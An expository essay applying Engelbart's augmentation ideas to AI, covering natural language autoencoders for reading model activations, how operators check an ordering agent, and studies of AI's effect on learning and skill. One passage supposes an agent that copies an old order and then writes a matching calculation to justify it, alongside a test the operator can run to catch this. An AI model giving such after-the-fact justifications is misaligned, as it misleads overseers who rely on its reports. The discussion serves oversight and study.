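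A newer method comes closer to providing a view on request. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two AI models together. One turns the activations at a single point in the model under study into a short English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, and the pairs trained for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

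The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

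The translation rules in this method are very unlike Engelbart's. They develop during training, nobody can read them, and the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model has just read. If the text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in it, though the general theme is usually right. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), further training does not make these errors less frequent.

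Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in how the method measures success. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the internal state, but a description can identify something without being true of it. At a party, "the man drinking champagne" may pick out the right person even if his glass contains sparkling water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were enough to pick the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The system's developer took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

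Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also intervened in the model. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the poem. In a similar experiment, the researchers edited a description of which answers would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the model's choice, but object that it could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a leaning toward certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

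Unlike a model's own account, interpretability can therefore provide both a description and an experiment that could prove it wrong. The best experiments are slow and cover only part of what the model does. Until that changes, anyone reading a display of an AI model's reasoning would do better to treat it as a hypothesis than as one of Engelbart's views.

### Two displays and the same correct order

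Suppose an AI agent recommends that a shop buy 600 cases of drinking water for a holiday week. The shop normally sells 400 cases a week, the holiday doubles sales, and 200 cases are in stock. One display shows only the recommendation. Another also shows the calculation: 400 × 2 (holiday) − 200 (stock) = 600. The operator approves the order with either display, and the order is correct. Nobody could tell from the approval or the shop's sales which display the operator used.

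The following week, the holiday is over and the shelves are empty, so the right order is 400. The agent leaves in the holiday doubling and recommends 800. An operator with the short display may think 800 is a lot, but she approves it because the empty shelves make a larger order seem reasonable. An operator with the calculation sees "× 2 (holiday)", knows that there is no holiday, and stops the order. The longer display helped her because it connected the recommendation to something she could check herself.

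A shop owner might still prefer the short display. If the calculation takes an extra minute to read and the operator approves 100 orders a day, reading it adds an hour and forty minutes to her day. That may be too much for an agent that rarely makes mistakes and a product as harmless as water. The case for the short display is weaker in a hospital pharmacy, where one wrong order could leave patients without a drug.

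The calculation is also worth reading only if the agent used it to set the order. If the agent had copied last year's order of 600 cases and then written a calculation to match, the screen would look the same and every figure on it would still be correct. The operator could check by telling the agent before the holiday to plan for a normal week. An order that came from the calculation would fall to 200, while one copied from last year would stay at 600.

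## How tools and practices change each other, and whether practices keep up

Engelbart expected new tools to keep prompting new practices, and those practices to change which tools people wanted and could use. He later called this co-evolution. Once agents began placing orders, for example, people needed new practices, such as telling an agent to plan for a normal week just to see whether its order changes. Co-evolution is central to Engelbart's case for augmentation, but it leaves open whether people can develop practices as fast as engineers develop tools.

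### The writing machine

Engelbart explains the idea with an imaginary writing machine that can, in today's terms, copy and paste. It looks like a fast electric typewriter, but it prints each character in a form that a sensor can recognize, partly through invisible components in the ink. The writer runs a stylus along a printed line, and the machine types the same words again. It also stores what the stylus has read, so the writer can sweep across a passage faster than the machine types, and the machine catches up later.

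Copying text is a minor clerical ability, near the bottom of the capability hierarchy. Engelbart traces what might happen above it:

1. The writer can quickly make a new draft by rearranging pieces of old ones and typing only the new words.
2. A first draft can be "a free outpouring of thoughts", because putting it in order later takes little work.
3. The writer can follow more complicated lines of thought, since a tangled draft no longer means hours of retyping.
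4. Records that are easy to update are worth keeping, so the writer starts special files that current work both uses and adds to.
5. The files make even more complex procedures practical.

Change can also move down the hierarchy. A new ability at a high level may give people a use for a simpler ability they already had but never needed. Engelbart gives no example, but a writer who starts keeping reusable files might begin to number every paragraph. Anyone can number paragraphs, but it has little use until someone needs to find one again.

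Engelbart thinks it would take a long time to exhaust the useful changes that follow from this one machine, and that human abilities have developed through such chains of changes since the first human brain. But each step in his example describes only what becomes practical, and people may not do it. Word processors let nearly every office worker copy and paste, yet many still write from the first sentence to the last and only occasionally move a paragraph.

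### A loop instead of a single gain

Engelbart also argues that improvements feed back into one another. Better ways of handling symbols help a person form better concepts and build a better mental structure from them. The person can then organize more powerful ways of handling symbols, and the loop starts again. He calls this "regenerative" and complains that most people first considering computers as aids imagine only a "one-pass" improvement.

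Suppose a buyer gets a spreadsheet that sorts suppliers' quotes. If the process stops after one pass, she just compares the quotes in ten minutes instead of an hour. If the loop continues, she sorts the quotes in several ways and notices that the cheapest suppliers tend to deliver late. She forms the concept of a "cost of delay", adds a column for it, and starts asking every supplier for delivery records, which she would not have thought to do before.

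How much the loop adds depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next round. If the first pass saves 20 hours a month and each later round saves half as much as the one before, the total is 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 hours, twice the one-pass gain. If each round saves only a tenth as much as the one before, the total is about 22 hours, and the loop hardly matters. Engelbart expected a "tremendous" payoff but did not estimate the carry-over. Each round also takes time, because a person has to notice something, work out a method and learn it. (His own research strategy, which he called bootstrapping, relied on the same feedback, with researchers using their improved tools to build better ones.)

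### The Tool System and the Human System

In *Evolving the Organization of the Future*, Engelbart (1980) added attitudes and beliefs to his list of parts and grouped everything except artifacts into a "Cultural System". He pointed out that new technology, however dramatic, contributes directly only to the artifacts, but that innovations in artifacts have almost always changed the other parts too.

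*Working Together* (Engelbart and Lehtman, 1988), an article for the computer magazine *BYTE*, uses the later names, Tool System and Human System. The Tool System is the equipment. The Human System consists of the skills, methods, languages, customs, procedures, training and organization structures that people need to use the equipment well. Customs and organization structures involve other people, whom the 1962 H-LAM/T checklist leaves out.

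Engelbart and Lehtman argue that the best design for either system depends on how well it matches the other. This is a stronger claim than saying that the two influence each other. A purchasing form with 40 fields may be ideal for a specialist who fills it in every day but hopeless for a shop assistant who sees it twice a year, so the best form depends on who will use it and how.

Engelbart and Hooper (1988), in *The Augmentation System Framework*, consider it hopeless to design the human and tool systems together as a whole, because the result is so complex. Engelbart (1992), in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, writes that people are far from able to redesign even one major part in a single pass, because so much of it depends on human processes. The whole system has been evolving for centuries and will keep evolving anyway. He therefore wanted organizations to guide that evolution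 and give "explicit attention" to the co-evolution of tools and people.

He also warned that large changes in scale bring qualitative changes. A mosquito as big as a human, he writes, could not stand, fly or breathe. He does not give the calculation, but if a 5-millimetre mosquito were enlarged 350 times, to 1.75 metres, its weight would grow with its volume, by 350³ or about 43 million times. The strength of its legs would grow only with their cross-section, by 350² or 122,500 times, so they would have to carry 350 times the load relative to their strength. Engelbart expected similar surprises from computers, because their speed and capacity were changing more than anything else organizations had had to adapt to in a few decades.

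No similar law of geometry applies to organizations, so the comparison cannot be used to predict what will change. It does fit the purchasing manager's case. She could direct ten of her agents' tasks a day herself, but she needs a different method, such as sampling, for 100 tasks of the same kind.

### Three claims about co-evolution

People who write about co-evolution may be making any of three claims:

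- Tools and practices affect each other.
- Changing them together achieves more than changing either alone.
- People can develop practices as fast as tools change.

The history of factories supports the claims that tools and practices influence each other and change together. As Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, factories at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same machines and layout. Productivity barely changed for decades. It rose when people reorganized the work around electricity and replaced the one central dynamo with a small motor on every machine.

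The same history counts against the claim that practices keep pace. Factories gained far more from changing tools and practices together than from a new motor alone, yet they took decades to do it. Large joint gains therefore don't guarantee that people will achieve them soon. If anything, the larger the gains, the more people lose by delay.

Engelbart believed the human side changes more slowly than the tools. In 1980 he wrote that skills, methods, roles and organization structures take "much longer to establish or change" than hardware or software. He advised companies to treat the human changes as the main factor in deciding whether to replace a computer system. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier* describes the Human System as evolving faster than ever but "still lagging way behind" what tools make possible, and warns of a serious risk of "de-augmentation".

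In 1962, Engelbart used the word "de-augment" for tying a pencil to a brick, which made the tool worse. The Institute uses it for a better tool that leaves people less capable, which can happen, at least for a while. An office that replaces a familiar filing system with a superior one that nobody has learned may be unable to find orders it once found in a minute. But the Institute gives no measurements of how long practices take to catch up or how much capability people lose in the meantime.

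### A model of the gap

A simple model helps to clarify what "keeping up" means. It is this reference's own, not Engelbart's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the tools advance by *a* units in each period. People start each period with a gap between what the tools allow and what their practices can use, and during the period they close a fraction *k* of it:

next gap = gap + *a* − *k* × gap

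The gap stops changing when *k* × gap equals *a*, so it settles at *a*/*k*. If *a* is 10 and *k* is 0.25, the gap is 10 after the first period, 17.5 after the second and about 30.5 after the fifth, and it eventually settles at 40.

At that point, practices improve by 10 units a period, as fast as the tools, but they remain 40 units behind, which is four periods of progress. Someone who compares only the speeds will miss this gap. If people learned twice as fast, the gap would settle at 20 units.

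If the advance itself instead grows by a constant percentage each period, say 10%, the gap eventually grows at the same rate and doubles about every seven periods. Learning faster makes the gap smaller at any given time but does not stop it from growing, because *k* cannot exceed 1.

With these figures, practices eventually settle at about 71% of what the tools allow, so people become more capable every period even though the gap between what the tools allow and what people have mastered keeps growing. That may be enough for someone who writes reports, but the growing gap is more of a concern for someone who has to supervise what the tools do.

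Nobody has measured *a* or *k* for a real workplace, so we cannot tell from the model which case applies. *k* may also change over time. People might give up and learn more slowly if tools change too often, or learn faster if the tools help teach them.

Engelbart's 1962 report describes how the market could keep tools from getting far ahead of practices. New equipment normally enters the market slowly, because the changes are small and people alter their habits a little at a time. They want more radical changes only later. On this account, manufacturers can't sell new tools until customers are ready to use them. Engelbart regarded the delay as a problem and wanted research to shorten it.

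### What spread from Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart's own laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center at Stanford Research Institute, is the closest thing to a historical test. Its staff developed NLS from 1963 to 1976 and used it for their daily work, so tools and practices changed together. A user kept one hand on the mouse and the other on a chord keyset, which had five piano-like keys. Pressing the keys singly or together gives 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1), enough for the alphabet, and holding down mouse buttons while doing so gives capitals, digits and symbols. A practised user could point and give commands without moving either hand to a keyboard.

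According to Engelbart and Lehtman, most of the team became proficient at typing with one hand. But the staff kept replacing the systems they had just got used to, and had to learn new roles and methods each time. They brought in psychologists and social scientists as observers, and recognized that they too had the resistance to change that new technology provokes in established organizations.

The laboratory is good evidence that practices can keep pace in a small, committed group that builds its own tools, but much weaker evidence that they can in an insurance office. Engelbart and Hooper recommended starting with small groups because they can go through a cycle of change quickly and their experiments cost less.

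Some of its practices also made the laboratory harder for outsiders to follow. In his book *Bootstrapping* (2000), the communication scholar Thierry Bardini describes visitors' astonishment at staff who signalled to each other across the room by holding their fingers in the positions for keyset chords (quoted in *Vision and Reality of Hypertext and Graphical User Interfaces*). In a review also titled *Bootstrapping*, Bernstein (2024) is uneasy that much of the book's evidence comes from a *roman à clef*, a novel about real people under invented names, although the group's electronic records reinforce it.

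Most of the tools did spread. According to the Computer History Museum, a map of NLS onto today's computing would have to include nearly all the core features. The keyset is the conspicuous exception. The engineer Ken Shirriff recounts in *A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset* (2025) that researchers who left for Xerox took both the mouse and the keyset with them. At Xerox the keyset was most popular for playing the shooting game Maze War. Apple then adopted the mouse, with one button instead of three, and dropped the keyset. David Liddle of Xerox recalled that the keyset tended "to slow people down" unless they were outstanding system programmers.

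People also get better at using the mouse with practice. When Engelbart's team compared pointing devices in 1966, inexperienced people had some trouble with the mouse, while experienced people thought it was the best. But a beginner can learn to use a mouse in minutes, and the keyset takes much longer to learn. So the public mostly adopted tools that fitted its existing practices or needed only small changes to them, as we would expect from Engelbart's account of the market.

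Price was an obstacle as well as difficulty. Access to NLS over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, cost $48,000 a year, and users of Augment, its commercial successor, complained that it was expensive and difficult. In 1987, the owners of Augment released a cheaper alternative called MiniBASE, a text editor for ordinary personal computers. It supported the keyset and did almost everything Engelbart had shown in 1968. It had little impact, although by then it was competing with Microsoft Word.

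Bardini regards the outcome as a loss. According to the summary on GUIdebook's *Bootstrapping* page, Engelbart's goal of co-evolution gave way to "less challenging terms", in which technology would progress and people would adapt to supposedly user-friendly products. In her history of hypertext, Belinda Barnet adds that ideas can also be ahead of equipment. According to the review *Memory Machines*, she treats Bush's memex, which was never built, as an "image of potentiality" that helped to bring NLS into being. In her chapter *Augmenting the Intellect* (2013), she writes that Engelbart had been describing the same vision to interviewers for over 60 years; for much of that time, he was waiting for tools as well as people.

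### Tricycles and bicycles

In his 2003 talk, Engelbart criticized the computer industry's devotion to "ease of use". An unskilled rider will find a tricycle much easier than a bicycle, but the benefits of learning to balance on two wheels far outweigh the effort. He was disappointed to hear that a leading search website had decided against offering more powerful tools because test users found them hard. He asked why anyone except a beginner should care how easy a tool is for people with little training.

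The best part of Engelbart's argument is that designers who test a tool only on people who are new to it will reject tools whose benefits come later. In 1992 he predicted that people would come to find new tools and practices "natural and easy to use" even if they had seemed unnatural at first. Van Speybroeck, in *Notes on Thierry Bardini's Bootstrapping*, summarizes Bardini's view that NLS was meant to improve the speed and quality of experienced users' work, not to fit people's existing habits.

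Beck makes a strong case for the other side in *Of Mice And Men*, a radio story about the keyset. She explains that Steve Jobs of Apple wanted customers to try a computer in a shop, understand it within minutes and buy it. Without people like Jobs, she suggests, a few enthusiasts might be using hard-to-learn computers while everyone else was too intimidated to use one at all.

A tool that is easy to learn can also be the better choice for the user. Suppose a harder tool takes 40 hours to learn and then saves five minutes a day. The user needs 480 working days, about two years, to get the time back. If it saves 30 minutes a day, 80 days are enough. The same tool can therefore be worth learning for a full-time editor but not for a colleague who writes a page a week.

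Engelbart wanted tools that were demanding to learn and also wanted them to evolve quickly, but by this calculation, faster change strengthens the case for easy tools. If a new version makes the old skill useless after a year, a user who saves five minutes a day recovers only about 18 of the 40 hours spent learning the tool.

The keyset may not have been worth learning for most people. Engelbart claimed that a six-year-old could learn it in less than a week. Shirriff tried one briefly, found it physically hard to press four keys at once, and did not want to spend the time learning it. In 2014, Beck reported on SIGCIS, a historians' mailing list, that people had told her Engelbart used the keyset for almost everything but switched to an ordinary keyboard for long texts. If so, the keyset mainly helped people who gave a lot of short commands, and by the 1980s many office workers had already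 learned to type.

A system can be easy for beginners and still offer more to experts. In 1988, Engelbart and Lehtman accepted that beginners need easy features, and that even experts are beginners in parts of a system they seldom use. They wanted the system to offer more advanced commands as people improved. Sarkar (2023), in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use*, argues that insisting on simplicity artificially limits what software can do, and proposes "negotiated complexity" as a better aim for programs with many features. Negotiated complexity is more reasonable than the position Engelbart took in 2003, because it lets people decide how much learning is worthwhile.

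Expertise still seems to help people use AI agents, even though anyone who can write a sentence can use one. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, skilled users had higher success rates. But people can now use an agent for years without learning the work it does. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) cites a remark by Bardini that the arguments against Engelbart always came down to letting the machine do the work. It then raises the question of how people will become skilled enough to take over when the machine fails. One of its examples is an almost fully automatic coffee machine, which anybody can use until something goes wrong inside. In the gap model, *k* would fall for people who use agents without learning the work, because nothing they do each day prompts them to learn it.

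### Whether human abilities set the limit

Another objection is that co-evolution is impossible because computers improve every year while human memory, attention and reading speed stay about the same. On this view, the tools must eventually outpace people.

In the programme he enclosed with his letter to Bush, Engelbart wrote that people's memory and powers of visualization are too weak to solve very many of their problems in their heads. But he argued that what people build from their basic abilities can keep improving. A concert pianist, for example, has the same ten fingers as a beginner but has learned to use them better. He also thought researchers might find basic abilities that no existing method uses. He expected further gains from fitting language, tools and methods to individuals, because these had evolved among large populations.

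The reply convincingly answers the claim that people cannot improve. It is less convincing about how fast they can improve, because of how Engelbart defines a basic capability. Although he does not count a finger's strength as basic, he suggests that the processes by which people gain strength and learn movements may be. If they are, people can learn an open-ended range of things, though the way they learn is nearly fixed. Better teaching and clearer displays could then speed up learning only to a certain limit.

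Groups can get around some of this limit, since one person can work out a method and thousands can copy it. In *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom*, Eugene Kim, who began working with Engelbart in 2000, doubts that the vast improvement in storing and sharing information since 1968 has improved our collective memory, partly because there is now so much information. His best example of practices that kept up is Wikipedia, where the software and its editors' habits together created an ability that no group had before. No single editor had to invent those habits. Kim noted that the example was already about 20 years old.

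### How fast developers have adapted to AI

Software development is a good place to look for a lag, because its tools are changing quickly and developers are used to learning new ones. In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 developers at Microsoft to take part in a survey. One question asked whether AI now let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. The analysis covers 331 answers:

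| What the developers described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45% |
| Work that used to be beyond their reach | 36.9% |
| New kinds of work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

The question was about new abilities, but the largest group named speed, the one-pass improvement that Engelbart complained about in 1962. Still, almost half of the answers described work that was new to the developer or new altogether, which is a lot of change within a few years.

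The survey covers a single moment, so it cannot show how fast practices are changing. Fewer than one in ten of the invited developers replied, and Microsoft sells AI tools. Some respondents who described familiar work may have been using new methods but mentioned only the time they saved.

Choudhuri and colleagues also cite evidence of rapid change. In a 2025 survey, 90% of technology professionals reported using AI at work. In February of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for telling an AI what you want and forgetting that the code exists. A year later, he was describing "agentic engineering", in which people coordinate agents and oversee their work. An influential developer can evidently revise his methods within a year. It is harder to know how many others have followed, and they have little time to benefit from learning a method that lasts only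 a year.

Other findings they cite suggest that practices have lagged behind tools. A study by He and colleagues looked at projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Developers worked faster at first, but their code became more complex, which contributed to a later slowdown. One plausible explanation is that the tool increased the amount of code before the projects had developed ways to keep it simple. Becker and colleagues found that developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. But their mistaken belief matters for the gap model, because people who don't notice a gap have no reason to close it.

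The Microsoft developers described two ways of closing the gap. Some used AI to learn new skills, and others wrote down what they knew as specifications, standards and tests of success for the agents to follow. Such instructions let a practice change a tool within hours, whereas Engelbart's typist would have had to wait for the manufacturer to change the machine.

Writing standards into the agents' instructions also moves methodology from the person to the artifact. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, though their survey did not test anyone's judgement. The developer who writes the instructions presumably understands them, but a new colleague who takes over the agents a year later will benefit from the standards on the first day without having made the mistakes that prompted them.

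## What experiments with AI show about each part of the model

Experiments can show whether such a colleague loses anything by skipping those mistakes. They can also test the H-LAM/T model. If language, methodology and training matter as much as Engelbart thought, how much people come to understand with the same tool should depend on their concepts, working methods and practice. If researchers repeatedly changed these and understanding stayed the same, there would be little reason to treat person, tools and practices as one system.

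The test is not very demanding, because most teachers would predict the same result without reading Engelbart. But the prediction could be wrong, and the size of each effect matters to anyone deciding what to improve.

### Performance with the tool, performance without it, and understanding

Suppose a traveller has an AI model write to a hotel in French. The quality of that letter is her assisted performance, and the quality of a letter she could write next month without help is her unaided performance. Her understanding of the tool's output is a third measure, which concerns whether she would notice if the letter confirmed a booking she wanted to cancel. Many people can read a French letter that they could not write, and an excellent AI-written letter doesn't show that its sender can read or write French.

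Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives symbols to the first part of this distinction. Y is what a person produces with the tool, and K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without it before and after a period of use. What the person has learned is the difference:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

You can't tell from a rise in Y whether ΔK is positive or negative. Learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder because learners must remember things and correct their own mistakes. A tool that removes this effort can therefore improve today's work while reducing what the person learns from it. Fan has no separate symbol for understanding the tool's output, and researchers seldom measure that understanding.

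Fan also separates the kind of help people receive from how much of the thinking they do themselves. One student may click through hints without thinking, while another checks every line of a finished answer. Researchers can assign the kind of help at random, but people decide how to use it. That decision is the part closest to Engelbart's methodology, which makes methodology the hardest part to test.

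### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

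The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the marks, although the paper reports 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The assistant saved little time, as the group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

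The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, and those with it ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how Trio works. The quiz asked people to read code and find faults in it, so it comes fairly close to measuring whether they could understand a tool's output. But it used prepared questions, not the code the assistant had written for each person.

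This comparison doesn't hold the artifact fixed, since only half of the programmers had the assistant. The model's prediction concerns differences among people who all had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of working:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
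| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve programmers who used the assistant to understand Trio scored about 69% on average, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The twelve who left the coding or debugging to it averaged about 33%. This half of the AI users accounted for nearly all of the gap in average score between programmers with and without AI.

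Two people had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the result. They scored more than twice as high as the four who delegated everything, though their work had looked much the same until they asked those questions. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so time spent on the code can't fully explain the higher scores.

These groups are very small, and their members chose how to work, so someone curious enough to ask how Trio handles errors might have scored well with any tool. Participants were also told to finish quickly, and they had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who needed it for work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less from the user, but the trial tested only a chat assistant.

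### A mathematics tutor with and without guardrails

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tried to build better working practices into the tool. Their trial involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

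The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use an open chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the estimated effects, which produce these scores when added to the averages of the students without AI:

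| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. A school that looked only at practice scores would wrongly conclude that both tools had taught the students a great deal.

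The students made a similar mistake. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more realistic. Those with AI rated their own learning lower, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy.

Students most often asked the open chatbot for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the same request ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. However, its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem. The researchers conclude that the harm came mainly from using the chatbot as a "crutch".

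The trial is better evidence about methodology than the programmers' six patterns, because the students did not choose which tool they got. But it doesn't quite hold the artifact fixed. The guarded tutor's instructions contained the correct solutions and common student mistakes, so its help was more accurate as well as different in kind. The software also enforced the tutor's method. A stricter test would give all the students the open chatbot and teach half of them to ask it for hints. If that half's exam scores did not drop, the result would be due to methodology and training alone.

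### Trials that found the opposite

Studies have found both gains and losses in unaided performance after people use AI. Fan summarizes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

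These averages conflict, but the differences within the trials are more consistent. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Liu and colleagues found harm mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

A group's average score can therefore depend on how many participants work in each way. Based on the programmers' scores, a group would average about 65%, close to the score of those without AI, if nine in ten people used the assistant to understand Trio, and about 37% if only one in ten did. This assumes that the way of working caused the scores, which nobody has established. According to Fan, three of the experiments randomized the kind of help, but none randomized how people divided the thinking between themselves and the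 tool.

Two trials of AI as a teaching aid had good results. Kumar and colleagues, also in Fan's review, had people practise empathic communication while an AI model evaluated and guided them. The 968 participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only ChatGPT's hints produced a statistically significant gain over no help, though the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly.

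Leaving more of the thinking to the learner isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues compared AI feedback that told students what to change with feedback that only prompted them to reflect. Direct advice roughly tripled the odds that students would revise their work, and combining the two did better still. Fan explains that novices often couldn't turn the reflective prompts into action. The trial measured revisions rather than learning, but it gives some support to Engelbart's view that the parts of the system have to fit one another, since a method that requires judgement is of little use to someone who hasn't yet had the training to exercise it.

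A better AI model may also improve learning less than one would expect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, found no statistically significant difference in learning between model versions, even though GPT-4 reasons better than its predecessor. This fits the idea that method matters more than the artifact, but the course tasks could also have been easy enough for either version.

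### Doctors who had used detection software

Medical researchers have studied what happens to a trained skill when software takes over part of the work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but a doctor who relies on the markings might become worse at finding adenomas without them.

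*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

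The study measured unaided performance in real work, where a missed growth can harm a patient. But the comparison was not randomized, and circumstances changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, almost doubled. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which may partly have been a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

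*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes other published criticisms. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures also did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination went from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

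Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems may become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. A doctor who looks less carefully may still be able to recognize every adenoma she looks at. In Engelbart's terms, her methodology would have changed while the results of her training remained. A reminder to slow down might then restore her detection rate, whereas she would need practice if she had lost the skill.

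A later trial used a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 millimetres:

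| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss.

The Norwegian result doesn't flatly contradict the Polish one, because both estimates are uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the equivalent figure was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The ranges overlap, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The less experienced doctors also completed the trial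 over about two years, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect may fade once the software is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 examinations with the software to 2,356 similar ones without it at a centre that had installed it in half of its examination units. Over three years, detection without the software did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, among the 53 doctors, those with high detection rates at the start continued to improve without the software, while the others showed no significant change.

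*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. The three studies don't settle whether detection software weakens doctors' skills, but they make a large, permanent and universal loss unlikely.

### Which skills people lose

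Research on earlier technologies found mixed effects on people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving skills. Casner and colleagues found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

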